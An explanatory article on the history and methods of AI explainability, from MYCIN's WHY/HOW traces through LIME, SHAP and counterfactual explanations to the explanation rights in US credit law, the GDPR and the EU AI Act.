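# Explainable AI, saliency maps and the probing of BERT, compared with interpretability for AI safety

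## What did people want from explanations of AI before AI safety took up the subject?

Interpretability is the study of what an AI model has learned and why it produces its outputs. Several research communities took it up separately, long before the current generation of language models. Explainable AI (XAI) researchers explain AI decisions to the people who use a system, build it, regulate it or are affected by it. Computer vision researchers developed saliency maps, which are heat maps laid over an image to mark the parts that mattered to a neural network's answer. Language processing researchers examined what models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, had learned about grammar, in work known as BERTology. AI safety researchers were worried instead that a capable system might be dangerous in ways that ordinary testing does not reveal.

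Explainable AI is the oldest of these traditions, and it began with programs that contained no neural network at all.

### Programs that could print their rules

In the 1970s and 1980s, much applied AI took the form of expert systems, programs built around hundreds of if-then rules that programmers wrote with the help of specialists. A group at Stanford University built MYCIN, one of the best known, to help physicians identify bacterial infections and choose antibiotics. Nearly all makers of commercial expert systems later copied its method of explanation.

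That facility started as a debugging aid. The group's own account, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, describes how Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule under consideration in the programming language LISP. His colleagues realised that the same rule in English would show a physician why the program wanted a piece of information. Looking back, the group gave five overlapping reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Physicians answer morally and legally for what they do with a program's advice, so they need to see its basis. When the group surveyed 200 physicians, good explanations came out as the most important requirement for a consultation system. (That is a finding about what physicians wanted. Whether explanations would improve their decisions is another matter.)

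*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, first published in 1977) reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN is trying to identify an organism. MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY, and the program displays rule 037, listing the conditions already settled separately from the one still open. The settled conditions are that the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and facultative, meaning that it can grow with or without oxygen. If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on a scale where 1.0 is definite) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria, many of which live in the gut.

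The physician types WHY again, this time to ask why the category matters. The program displays rule 003, which uses the category to identify the organism. The physician then types HOW 1.3 to ask how the program concluded that the organism is facultative, the condition numbered 1.3 in its first answer. That conclusion came from rule 027, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. Finally, the physician types HOW 1.1 to ask about the gram stain, and the program answers "You said so" and refers to question 11.

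During a consultation, MYCIN builds a "history tree". Each node holds a goal, such as finding the organism's category, and records which question the program asked the user, which rules it tried, which succeeded and which condition made the others fail. WHY moves up the tree towards the top goal, and HOW moves back down a branch. Programmers built every rule from a library of 60 basic functions. Each function has an English template with blanks to fill, so the physician reads the same rules that the program has just executed.

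### Why an accurate trace was not enough

William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN group, found that MYCIN's rules did not explain enough when he tried to teach medical students from them through a tutoring program named GUIDON. His 1983 analysis, *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, discusses a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The reason for the rule is that the drug settles in developing bone and blackens the permanent teeth, but MYCIN does not contain this reason. A physician who already knows it needs only the reminder, but a student who sees only the rule cannot judge when a grave infection might justify the risk of stained teeth.

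Explaining the order of MYCIN's questions had the same problem. The program tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, which is the order in which its builders typed them in. It asks about alcoholism before steroids because rule 535 comes before rule 543, which is an accurate explanation but has no medical use.

Clancey reports that physicians, when asked, often could not say why the rules they followed were correct, or offered reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reciting steps they consciously took. One can also keep asking for the reason behind each reason. For the tetracycline rule, this eventually leads to the theory of chemical bonding, though most people are satisfied with an explanation of the drug's effect on teeth. Where an explanation should stop depends on what the listener already knows and what they need it for. Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology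 of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) claimed less for such justifications, calling them "post-hoc design rationales" that help later readers see why someone wrote a rule but do not prove the rule correct.

Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, reached much the same conclusion from a program that advised on digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in overdose. In 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask aloud any questions that occurred to them. The trials were informal, and he did not formally analyze the results. When one user asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose, Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug.

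The program could only translate its own code into English. When asked how it handled calcium, it printed that it set a reduction factor to 0.75 if the blood level exceeded 10, along with record-keeping steps that meant nothing to a physician. It could not explain why calcium mattered, because the programmer knew the reason but had no need to include it in the code. Swartout compares the program to a cook who can follow a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder does.

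His remedy was a system called XPLAIN, in which an automatic programmer wrote the advisor from explicit medical knowledge. Part of that knowledge was a causal model, which included the facts that low potassium and digitalis each make a dangerous heart rhythm more likely. Another part was a set of general principles, such as giving a patient less of a drug when a finding adds to a danger the drug also creates. XPLAIN recorded every step from goal to finished code, so a user who asked why they had to enter a potassium level could read the causal argument as well as the instruction. The drawback was that somebody had to state the medical theory in full before the program existed.

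### What learned networks changed

With a neural network, nobody states the theory. A network is a large calculation made of simple units arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each later layer works on the previous layer's numbers, and the last layer gives an output, such as a score for "cat". A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and applies a simple fixed function, such as replacing negative totals with zero. The result is the unit's activation. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −0.2, the activation is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. The weights normally stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input.

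A gradient measures how fast one number in the calculation changes when another changes slightly. In the small example, raising the first input from 2 to 2.1 raises the activation from 0.4 to 0.45, so the gradient of the activation with respect to that input is 0.5. During training, an algorithm computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to each weight, shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over many examples.

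A MYCIN-style trace of a neural network would be entirely accurate but unreadable, because it would list every multiplication and addition, and a large network performs billions of them. XPLAIN's solution of recording the programmer's reasons wouldn't work either, because no programmer had reasons for the individual weights.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched its XAI programme in May 2017. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha describe the intended beneficiary as an end user who depends on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which recommendations to pursue or an operator sending an autonomous vehicle on a mission. The programme funded three lines of work. The first, "deep explanation", altered deep networks so that they learned more explainable features, or added a component that generated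 explanations. The second developed models with a readable structure, such as lists of rules. The third, "model induction", treated the original model as a black box and inferred a simpler approximate model from how the original's outputs varied with its inputs.

The programme was based on the belief that the most accurate methods tend to be the least explainable. Gunning and Aha illustrate this with a chart they call notional, so it reflects a common impression at the time rather than measurements.

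DARPA proposed to judge success in a more distinctive way, by the effect of explanations on people. Eleven teams built systems, and another studied the psychology of explanation. Experimenters were to compare users who received full explanations, partial explanations or none, and users of a conventional system that could not produce explanations. They would measure users' satisfaction, their performance on the task, how well they could predict the system's behaviour, and whether they trusted the system when they should.

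The programme ended in 2021. Its official retrospective, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), again states the goal as helping end users to understand, trust and manage AI systems. DARPA counted about 12,700 participants in the user studies, about 10,800 of them unsupervised. Users preferred systems that gave explanations with their decisions, but the explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for the help to matter. The preference alone is weak evidence, since a person can like an explanation that has little to do with what the system computed.

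The vision and language researchers were less interested in end users. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes how Zeiler and Fergus in 2014 visualised what the parts of an image-recognition network had learned to detect. Early layers picked out edges, and deeper ones responded to more complex patterns. Saliency maps have a narrower purpose, which is to show which parts of a given picture led to the network's answer. They can help catch a network that is right for a bad reason. In an often-repeated case, an image classifier had learned to recognise horses by a copyright tag that appeared on the horse photographs.

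In language research, the typical tool was the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as part of speech, from a model's activations. Barez and colleagues place the heyday of this work between 2016 and 2019. BERT was an obvious model to study because its transformer design was then new. Researchers wanted to know how much grammar a network learns without being taught any. This was a scientific question, and no patient or loan applicant needed the answer. The label "mechanistic interpretability", for work that tries to identify the computations behind a model's behaviour, became established later.

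### One word for several aims

Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that researchers called their models interpretable as if everyone agreed on what that meant. He found that they wanted different things. Many wanted to trust a model, which might mean being confident in its accuracy, feeling comfortable with it, or knowing that it errs only where people do too. Some hoped to discover causes in the data. Others wanted to know whether a model would still work when conditions changed, to give a human decision-maker useful information, or to check that decisions were fair. A method that meets one of these aims does not necessarily meet the others. For example, a heat map may help a radiologist read one scan without showing how well the model will work with a new scanner.

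Lipton also distinguished three meanings of "transparent". A model might be transparent because a person can work through its whole calculation in reasonable time, because each input and weight has an intuitive meaning, or because people understand the learning procedure, even if they can't follow the model it produced. By the first standard, he pointed out, a rule list of unmanageable length can be less transparent than a small neural network, so belonging to a particular family of models isn't enough to make a model interpretable.

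He distinguished transparency from post-hoc explanation, and that distinction has lasted. A post-hoc explanation is computed after training and doesn't change the model. An inherently interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, is simple enough for a person to read its reasoning directly.

Explanations also differ in scope. MYCIN's WHY and HOW concerned one patient, but a user could also ask how it decides in general that an organism might be streptococcus. Most saliency maps explain one decision. A regulator or developer often wants to understand the whole model, and explanations of single decisions, even many of them, do not necessarily provide that understanding.

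The most important distinction for judging evidence is between faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a person. Clancey gives a medical example of a convincing explanation that isn't true. Teachers long told students to think of bacteria "eating glucose" to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Biologists have discredited this explanation, but it is still a good way to remember the sign.

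The same thing can happen with a program. Swartout warned against "canned text", explanations that a programmer writes in advance and attaches to parts of the code, because someone can change the code without updating the text. Suppose the digitalis program stored the sentence "The dose is lower because the patient's calcium is high", and a programmer later rewrote that step so that the reduction depended only on age. A physician treating an elderly patient with high calcium would read a medically sound reason for a sensible dose, although the program had not used the calcium level. A sceptic could discover this by comparing the sentence with the code. A trained network has no readable code to compare, so testing whether a post-hoc explanation is faithful requires another method.

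## How do LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals explain a single decision?

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to score loan applications from 0 to 100 and lends to anyone who scores at least 70. An applicant who earns £30,000 a year and has a clean repayment record scores 60, so the bank refuses her. The MYCIN group could print the rules their program used, but the network contains no such rule behind the 60. Anyone with access to the network can still feed it altered applications and see how the score changes. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations, which are among the best-known post-hoc explanations, work this way.

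Say that withholding information about this applicant changes her score as follows:

| What the network receives | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither income nor repayment record | 10 |
| Income only | 30 |
| Repayment record only | 20 |
| Both | 60 |

Income adds 20 points on its own but 40 when the network already has the repayment record. So it isn't obvious how much her income contributed, and LIME and SHAP can give different answers.

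### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It is model-agnostic because it treats any model as a black box. The hope is that a network too complicated to summarise as a whole behaves simply enough to summarise near one applicant.

An analyst starts by making many altered copies of the application, each with a random selection of its features switched off, and records the network's score for each copy. The analyst then fits a small linear model to these scores, which adds a fixed number of points for each feature present to a base score. The analyst chooses the numbers that best match the network's scores, giving more weight to copies that more closely resemble the original, and the points for each feature are the explanation.

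In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the network, x is the application and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use the penalty to cap the number of features in the explanation. L is the weighted error over the altered copies:

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy of the original input x, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which features z keeps. The weight πₓ(z) equals exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance between x and z, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

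With two features there are only four possible copies, the ones in the table. The best-fitting formula depends on σ, even though the applicant and the network stay the same. If σ is very large, all four copies count equally and the formula gives 30 points for income and 20 for the record. If σ is smaller, so that each missing feature cuts a copy's weight to a quarter, the formula gives 36 and 26. As σ shrinks further, the values approach 40 and 30, which is what each feature adds when the other is already present.

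The choice can matter more when a feature takes many values. Suppose the score climbs steeply with income up to £35,000 and then levels off. An analyst who samples incomes close to £30,000 will conclude that income was decisive, while one who samples incomes up to £100,000 may conclude that it hardly mattered. Chance also affects the result, since the copies are random. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this randomness because it weights the copies, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists the sampling among several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

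Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two other limits. If the network is strongly non-linear even close to the applicant, no linear formula will be faithful, although the analyst can measure and report the error. The features used in the explanation may also be the wrong ones. A model that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole picture, so a list of which patches were present cannot explain the label.

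"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested its faithfulness on classifiers of product reviews that used no more than ten features for any one review, so the correct features were known. LIME recovered over 90% of them on average. This is good evidence, but the models were simple enough to understand without LIME. A more practical example was a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanations pointed to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer who sees this knows that the classifier will be less accurate on text from other sources.

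### SHAP

SHAP is based on an idea from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley asked how a group of players should divide what they earn together when each player's contribution depends on who else takes part. In the loan example, the features are the players and the score is what they earn. If the features are added one at a time, a feature's Shapley value is the number of points it adds to the score, averaged over all possible orders.

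Our applicant has two features, which we can add in two orders. If we add income first, the score rises from 10 to 30, and adding the record then raises it to 60. If we add the record first, the score rises from 10 to 20, and adding income then raises it to 60. Income adds 20 in one order and 40 in the other, so its Shapley value is the average, 30. The record adds 30 and 10, so its value is 20. The two values sum to the whole rise of 50.

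For n features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the score when the network has only the features in the set S, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out feature i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i.

Shapley values are attractive because they are the only way of dividing the score that meets certain conditions, or axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, set out the usual ones:

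- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole difference in score.
- Symmetry: two features that play the same part in the model, and have the same values, get equal credit.
- Dummy: a feature that never affects the score gets zero.
- Linearity: if a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) extends this result to a wider group of explanation methods and calls its version SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. The paper points out that LIME and five other methods all produce a base value plus a sum of contributions. It proves that, within this class, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The contributions must add up to the model's output, missing features must get a contribution of zero, and the contribution assigned to a feature must not fall when the model changes so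 that the feature contributes more.

LIME can violate the first of these. In the version that gave 36 and 26, the base score is −2.8, so the formula predicts 59.2 for an applicant who scored 60. Lundberg and Lee showed that different weights would fix this. Their method, Kernel SHAP, uses the same kind of regression as LIME but forces the formula to match the network exactly when all features are present and when none are. For our applicant, Kernel SHAP gives 30 and 20.

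Exact calculation takes a lot of computing time because the number of sets of features doubles with every added feature. An application with 20 fields has just over a million sets, so analysts usually test a sample.

The bank refused the applicant even though both of her features have positive SHAP values. Those values explain why she scored 60 instead of 10, but she presumably wants to know why she didn't reach 70.

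### What does it mean for a feature to be absent?

The Shapley calculation starts from the four scores in the table, which have to be computed first. Even when income is left out, the network needs a number in the income field to produce a score. Sundararajan and Najmi found many ways to choose that number, and the results differed so much that they considered the uniqueness proof "meaningless" as a reason to prefer any particular version of the method.

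The simplest option is a baseline, in which the analyst replaces the applicant's income with that of a reference applicant, so the result depends on who that person is. The two main alternatives average over many applicants. For interventional Shapley values, the analyst fills the missing fields with other people's values, regardless of what the known fields contain. For conditional Shapley values, which some researchers call observational, the analyst uses only values that fit the known fields. If the known fields show that the applicant is 20, for instance, the analyst fills in the length of her credit history from other 20-year-olds.

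Interventional and conditional SHAP values can differ on whether a feature mattered at all. Suppose a simpler network scores our applicant on income alone. The average score is 40, her income brings her to 60, and her postcode reveals her income exactly. Interventional values give income 20 points and postcode zero. Conditional values give each of them 10, because knowing either one is enough to predict her score of 60.

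Sundararajan and Najmi saw the same effect in a linear model that predicted the progression of diabetes. The model did not use seven of its ten variables, but conditional values gave credit to all seven. They also noticed that when data is sparse, all the features can get equal credit whatever the model does. This happens if the analyst requires exact matches and no other applicant shares any of the applicant's values.

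Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat the choice between conditional and interventional values as a question about causes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a recent survey of the mathematics, reports that they object to conditional values for confusing association with causation, and recommend interventional values for almost all uses. It also reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite position for risk management, arguing that interventional values test the model on combinations that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history, and so are implausibly large for correlated features. A dishonest lender can also exploit unrealistic test inputs to hide bias from LIME and SHAP. Conditional values avoid such inputs, but *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*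 (2023) points out that they require estimates of how the features vary together, which are hard to make. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values, then simplified the calculation by assuming independent features, which in effect gives interventional values.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the right version depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and reset up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking.

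The result was almost inevitable because, in a linear model, a feature's interventional SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the output changes when someone resets the feature to the average. The underlying point is still sound, since an applicant gains nothing by changing a feature the bank's model ignores.

Their other experiment used data from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes. They fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group, then checked which ranking recovered more of the 40. The conditional values did better here. A biologist looking for genes to test cares more about the disease than about one fitted model, so it helps to share credit among genes that carry the same information.

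The interventional version seems better for a refused applicant, because her question is about this bank's model. An investigator who suspects that postcode is a proxy for ethnicity might prefer the conditional version, which can give credit to a characteristic that the bank left out of the model. Chen and colleagues suggest this use, but add that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

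### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have led to a different decision. In their example, a bank tells a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 that it would have approved the loan had the income been £45,000. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and they thought none of this required explaining the model's internal logic.

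To find a counterfactual, one searches for an altered application x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The target score y′ is 70 here. The first term penalises the gap between the altered application's score and the target, and d measures how far the altered application is from the real one. The analyst solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the score is close enough to 70. This reverses training, because the weights stay fixed and the algorithm changes the application.

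Many different changes to an application can usually reach the target. Suppose the network also uses the size of the loan, which we have held fixed until now. Every extra £1,500 of income adds a point, and so does every £500 off the loan. Our applicant needs ten more points. She could earn £15,000 more, borrow £5,000 less, or combine the two, for example by earning £7,500 more and borrowing £2,500 less.

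The distance d determines which of these counts as the smallest change. In pounds, borrowing £5,000 less is the smaller change. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies between people. If that is £10,000 for income and £2,000 for loan size, the rise in income has a distance of 1.5 and the smaller loan 2.5. Using this measure, the bank would tell her to earn more. Both statements about the model are true, but asking for a smaller loan is probably the only change she can make this week.

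Wachter and colleagues ran into this with a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They asked what changes would give each student an average prediction. One student with a below-average prediction had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With a plain squared distance, the counterfactual had an exam score of 20.6 and a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible on the usual four-point scale. With the distance they recommend, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

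They often advise giving people several counterfactuals, chosen with regard to what each person can realistically change. However, the search does not model how changes are connected. Our applicant might have to change jobs to earn £45,000, and a short time in a new job might lower her score. Wachter and colleagues reply that a reliable causal model is very hard to build, and that treating the fields as independent is sensible when someone is checking a file for errors.

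A counterfactual is easier to verify than a LIME or SHAP explanation. Anyone with access to the network can submit the altered application and see whether it scores 70. But each counterfactual shows only some of the ways the decision depends on the facts. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which showed that race affected the network's predictions for them. The counterfactuals for white students did not change race, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the network ignored it.

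### How often do the methods disagree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Twenty-two said they almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, because the methods use different scales. They were concerned when the methods produced different top features, ranked features in a different order, or differed on whether a feature counted for or against a decision.

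Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Suppose LIME's three most important features for our applicant are income, repayment record and loan size, in that order, while SHAP's are income, loan size and years in her job. Feature agreement is the share of features that appear on both lists, here two out of three. Rank agreement counts only features in the same position on both lists, here just income, so it is one out of three. Sign agreement counts features that appear on both lists and push the score in the same direction, and signed rank agreement also requires the same position. The other two measures, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, compare the order of any set of features the user cares about.

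"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data, possibly because it had 20 features instead of seven. On news articles, most pairs had rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words, where rank agreement is the share of those words that both methods put in the same position.

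The level of agreement varied. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on photographs that the researchers had divided into large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two of the gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 when compared pixel by pixel. Some of the higher scores also mean little. On the defendants' data, the researchers compared each method's top five features out of seven, and any two such lists must share at least three.

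They then showed pairs of explanations to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which one they would rely on when the two conflicted. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and a method called Gradient × Input in only 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published. Another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition is worrying because it favours plausible explanations, and a faithful explanation of a model that has learned something wrong may look odd.

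Fourteen participants said they met such conflicts in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of deciding, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues report the first two groups together as 86%, but this is 12 of only 14 people, so the percentage makes the result sound more solid than it is.

LIME and SHAP can conflict without either being mistaken. LIME's 36 and 26 and SHAP's 30 and 20 are both correct calculations from the same four scores, but they measure slightly different things. A bank, however, would probably present either pair simply as "the reasons" for the refusal. Agreement between methods does not prove that they are faithful to the model, and theorists have since proved limits on what attributions of this kind can reveal. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way of training models so that explanation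 methods conflict less, but agreement produced by such training is weaker evidence that the methods are right.

### Use with large language models

Researchers were still adapting Shapley values to large language models in 2025 and 2026. Suppose the bank gives the applicant's covering letter to a language model. The players are now tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model reads. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) notes that computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every subset of the tokens. A letter of only 30 tokens has more than a billion subsets.

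*TokenShapley* (2025) avoids this heavy computation by using a nearest-neighbour model, which looks up similar examples and allows Shapley values to be calculated exactly. It aims to trace parts of an answer to the text the language model was given, and it improved attribution accuracy by 11 to 23% on two benchmarks. However, the calculation is exact only for the nearest-neighbour model, so the result is better evidence of where the support for an answer lies than of how the language model produced it.

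Shapley's axioms assume that each set of features has one fixed value, but language models often give different answers to the same input. If the model scores an application 60 on one run and 55 on the next, a feature it ignores can appear to have contributed five points. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) studied language models used for decision support and found that only some ways of calculating Shapley values keep the axioms' guarantees. Users also have to trade speed against closeness to the exact values.

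SHAP divides a number among the input tokens, so when the output is free text, someone must first choose that number. TokenSHAP uses the similarity between the responses with and without a token. Depending on the similarity measure, a letter that changes from "we can offer you" to "we cannot offer you" might count as almost the same. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) argues that Shapley values have no well-founded theory for language models, especially for open-ended writing.

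The case for Shapley values is stronger when the model returns a definite prediction. *Shapley in Context* (2026) applies the baseline version to language models' predictions from financial text, and reports that the method satisfies a set of axioms based on knowledge of the field. The paper recommends the method for risk management in finance, but lists the amount of computation it requires as a notable limitation.

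## What explanations does the law require, and can these methods supply them?

The loan applicant from the earlier example scored 60 when she needed 70. What the bank must tell her depends on where she lives. American and EU law describe what an explanation has to contain but don't prescribe LIME, SHAP or any other method, so lenders, regulators and courts have to decide whether a given method provides that content.

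### Refused credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1970s anti-discrimination law, and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a refused applicant to a statement of reasons, either immediately or on request. Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023), a law firm's briefing, quotes the main requirements. The reasons must be specific, be the principal ones, and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". Telling an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

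The duty is otherwise modest. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. Skadden's *CFPB Applies Adverse Action Notification Requirement* (2024) notes that the commentary's guidance on credit scoring has not changed materially in more than 20 years.

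That guidance is older than LIME and SHAP, but it deals with the same problem of choosing a comparison. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed or among all applicants. It then reports the factors on which she fell furthest below that average.

These comparisons can produce different reasons for the same refusal. Suppose our applicant earns £30,000 and wants to borrow £10,000. People who only just pass also borrow £10,000 on average, but they earn £45,000. Each £1,500 of income is worth one point, so her income puts her ten points behind them and is the reason for the refusal. Suppose also that applicants as a whole earn £28,000 and borrow £8,000 on average. Compared with them, she has a slightly better income, but her larger loan loses her four points, at one point per £500, so the reason is the size of the loan. The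 commentary allows the bank to use either comparison.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. When it announced the first, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms. Under the second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), a lender could not tick the nearest item on the checklist in Regulation B's sample forms if that item did not accurately identify the real reason. Another law firm, Covington, objected in *CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds with Existing Law* (2023) that the agency had departed from existing law and had not consulted the public.

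The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, together with dozens of other documents, and its list *Withdrawn Guidance* still included them in June 2026. The circulars were policy statements for the authorities that enforce the law, and withdrawing them did not change the Act or Regulation B. A lender that uses a neural network must still give the applicant specific, accurate reasons, but it is less clear how strictly the agency will enforce this.

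### Did the GDPR contain a right to explanation?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that computers make alone, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, state her point of view and contest the decision.

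Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to tell people about such decision-making when obtaining their data, and Article 15 lets people ask about it later. All three entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and envisaged consequences for them.

The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, part of the introductory text, but in none of these articles. The recital says that people should be able "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Courts use recitals to interpret EU legislation, but a recital cannot create a binding right by itself.

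Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, expected the GDPR to create such a right in effect. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disagreed in a 2017 paper, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They argued that legislators had considered putting an explanation among the binding safeguards and had left it in the recital. They also relied on timing. Organisations must supply the information under Articles 13 and 14 before any decision exists, so it can only be a general account of how the system works. Article 15 uses the same words, which suggested to them that it promises no more. (Wachter and Mittelstadt meant their counterfactual explanations, from the same year, as something organisations could offer whether or not the law required it.)

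Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information is meaningful only if the person can do something with it, such as contest a decision. They also doubted that the system and the decision can be separated so neatly. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, someone who understands its logic and knows its input data can work out why it produced a particular result.

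### The case of the €10 phone contract

An Austrian woman, identified in court papers as CK, brought the dispute to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A mobile phone operator had refused her a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The operator made the final decision, but as Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* explains, the CJEU had already ruled in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the business receiving it "draws strongly" on it.

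Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her indicated very good credit standing, although the assessment behind the refusal had found her not creditworthy enough to pay €10 a month. An Austrian court ruled that she had not received enough information. When she tried to enforce that ruling, another court appointed an expert to determine what information the company had to give her. This included the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The company would also have to list the scores produced by the same rule over the surrounding year so that she could check the information.

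In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU settled the main question by holding, in agreement with the opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result in their case. Even if the system is complicated, the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how.

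The Court did not accept a complex formula or a description of every step as enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The neural-network equivalent of a MYCIN trace would therefore fail, even though it is perfectly accurate. The Court suggested that the Austrian judges might instead find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet would also have to explain why the result it had sent her differed from the one the operator used.

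The company had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that in such a case the company must hand the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Member states can't adopt a general rule that trade secrets prevail, as Austrian law did.

### The AI Act and the 2026 postponement

Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a person makes the decision with help from an AI system. Someone affected can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role in the decision procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including assessments of creditworthiness. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that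 the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

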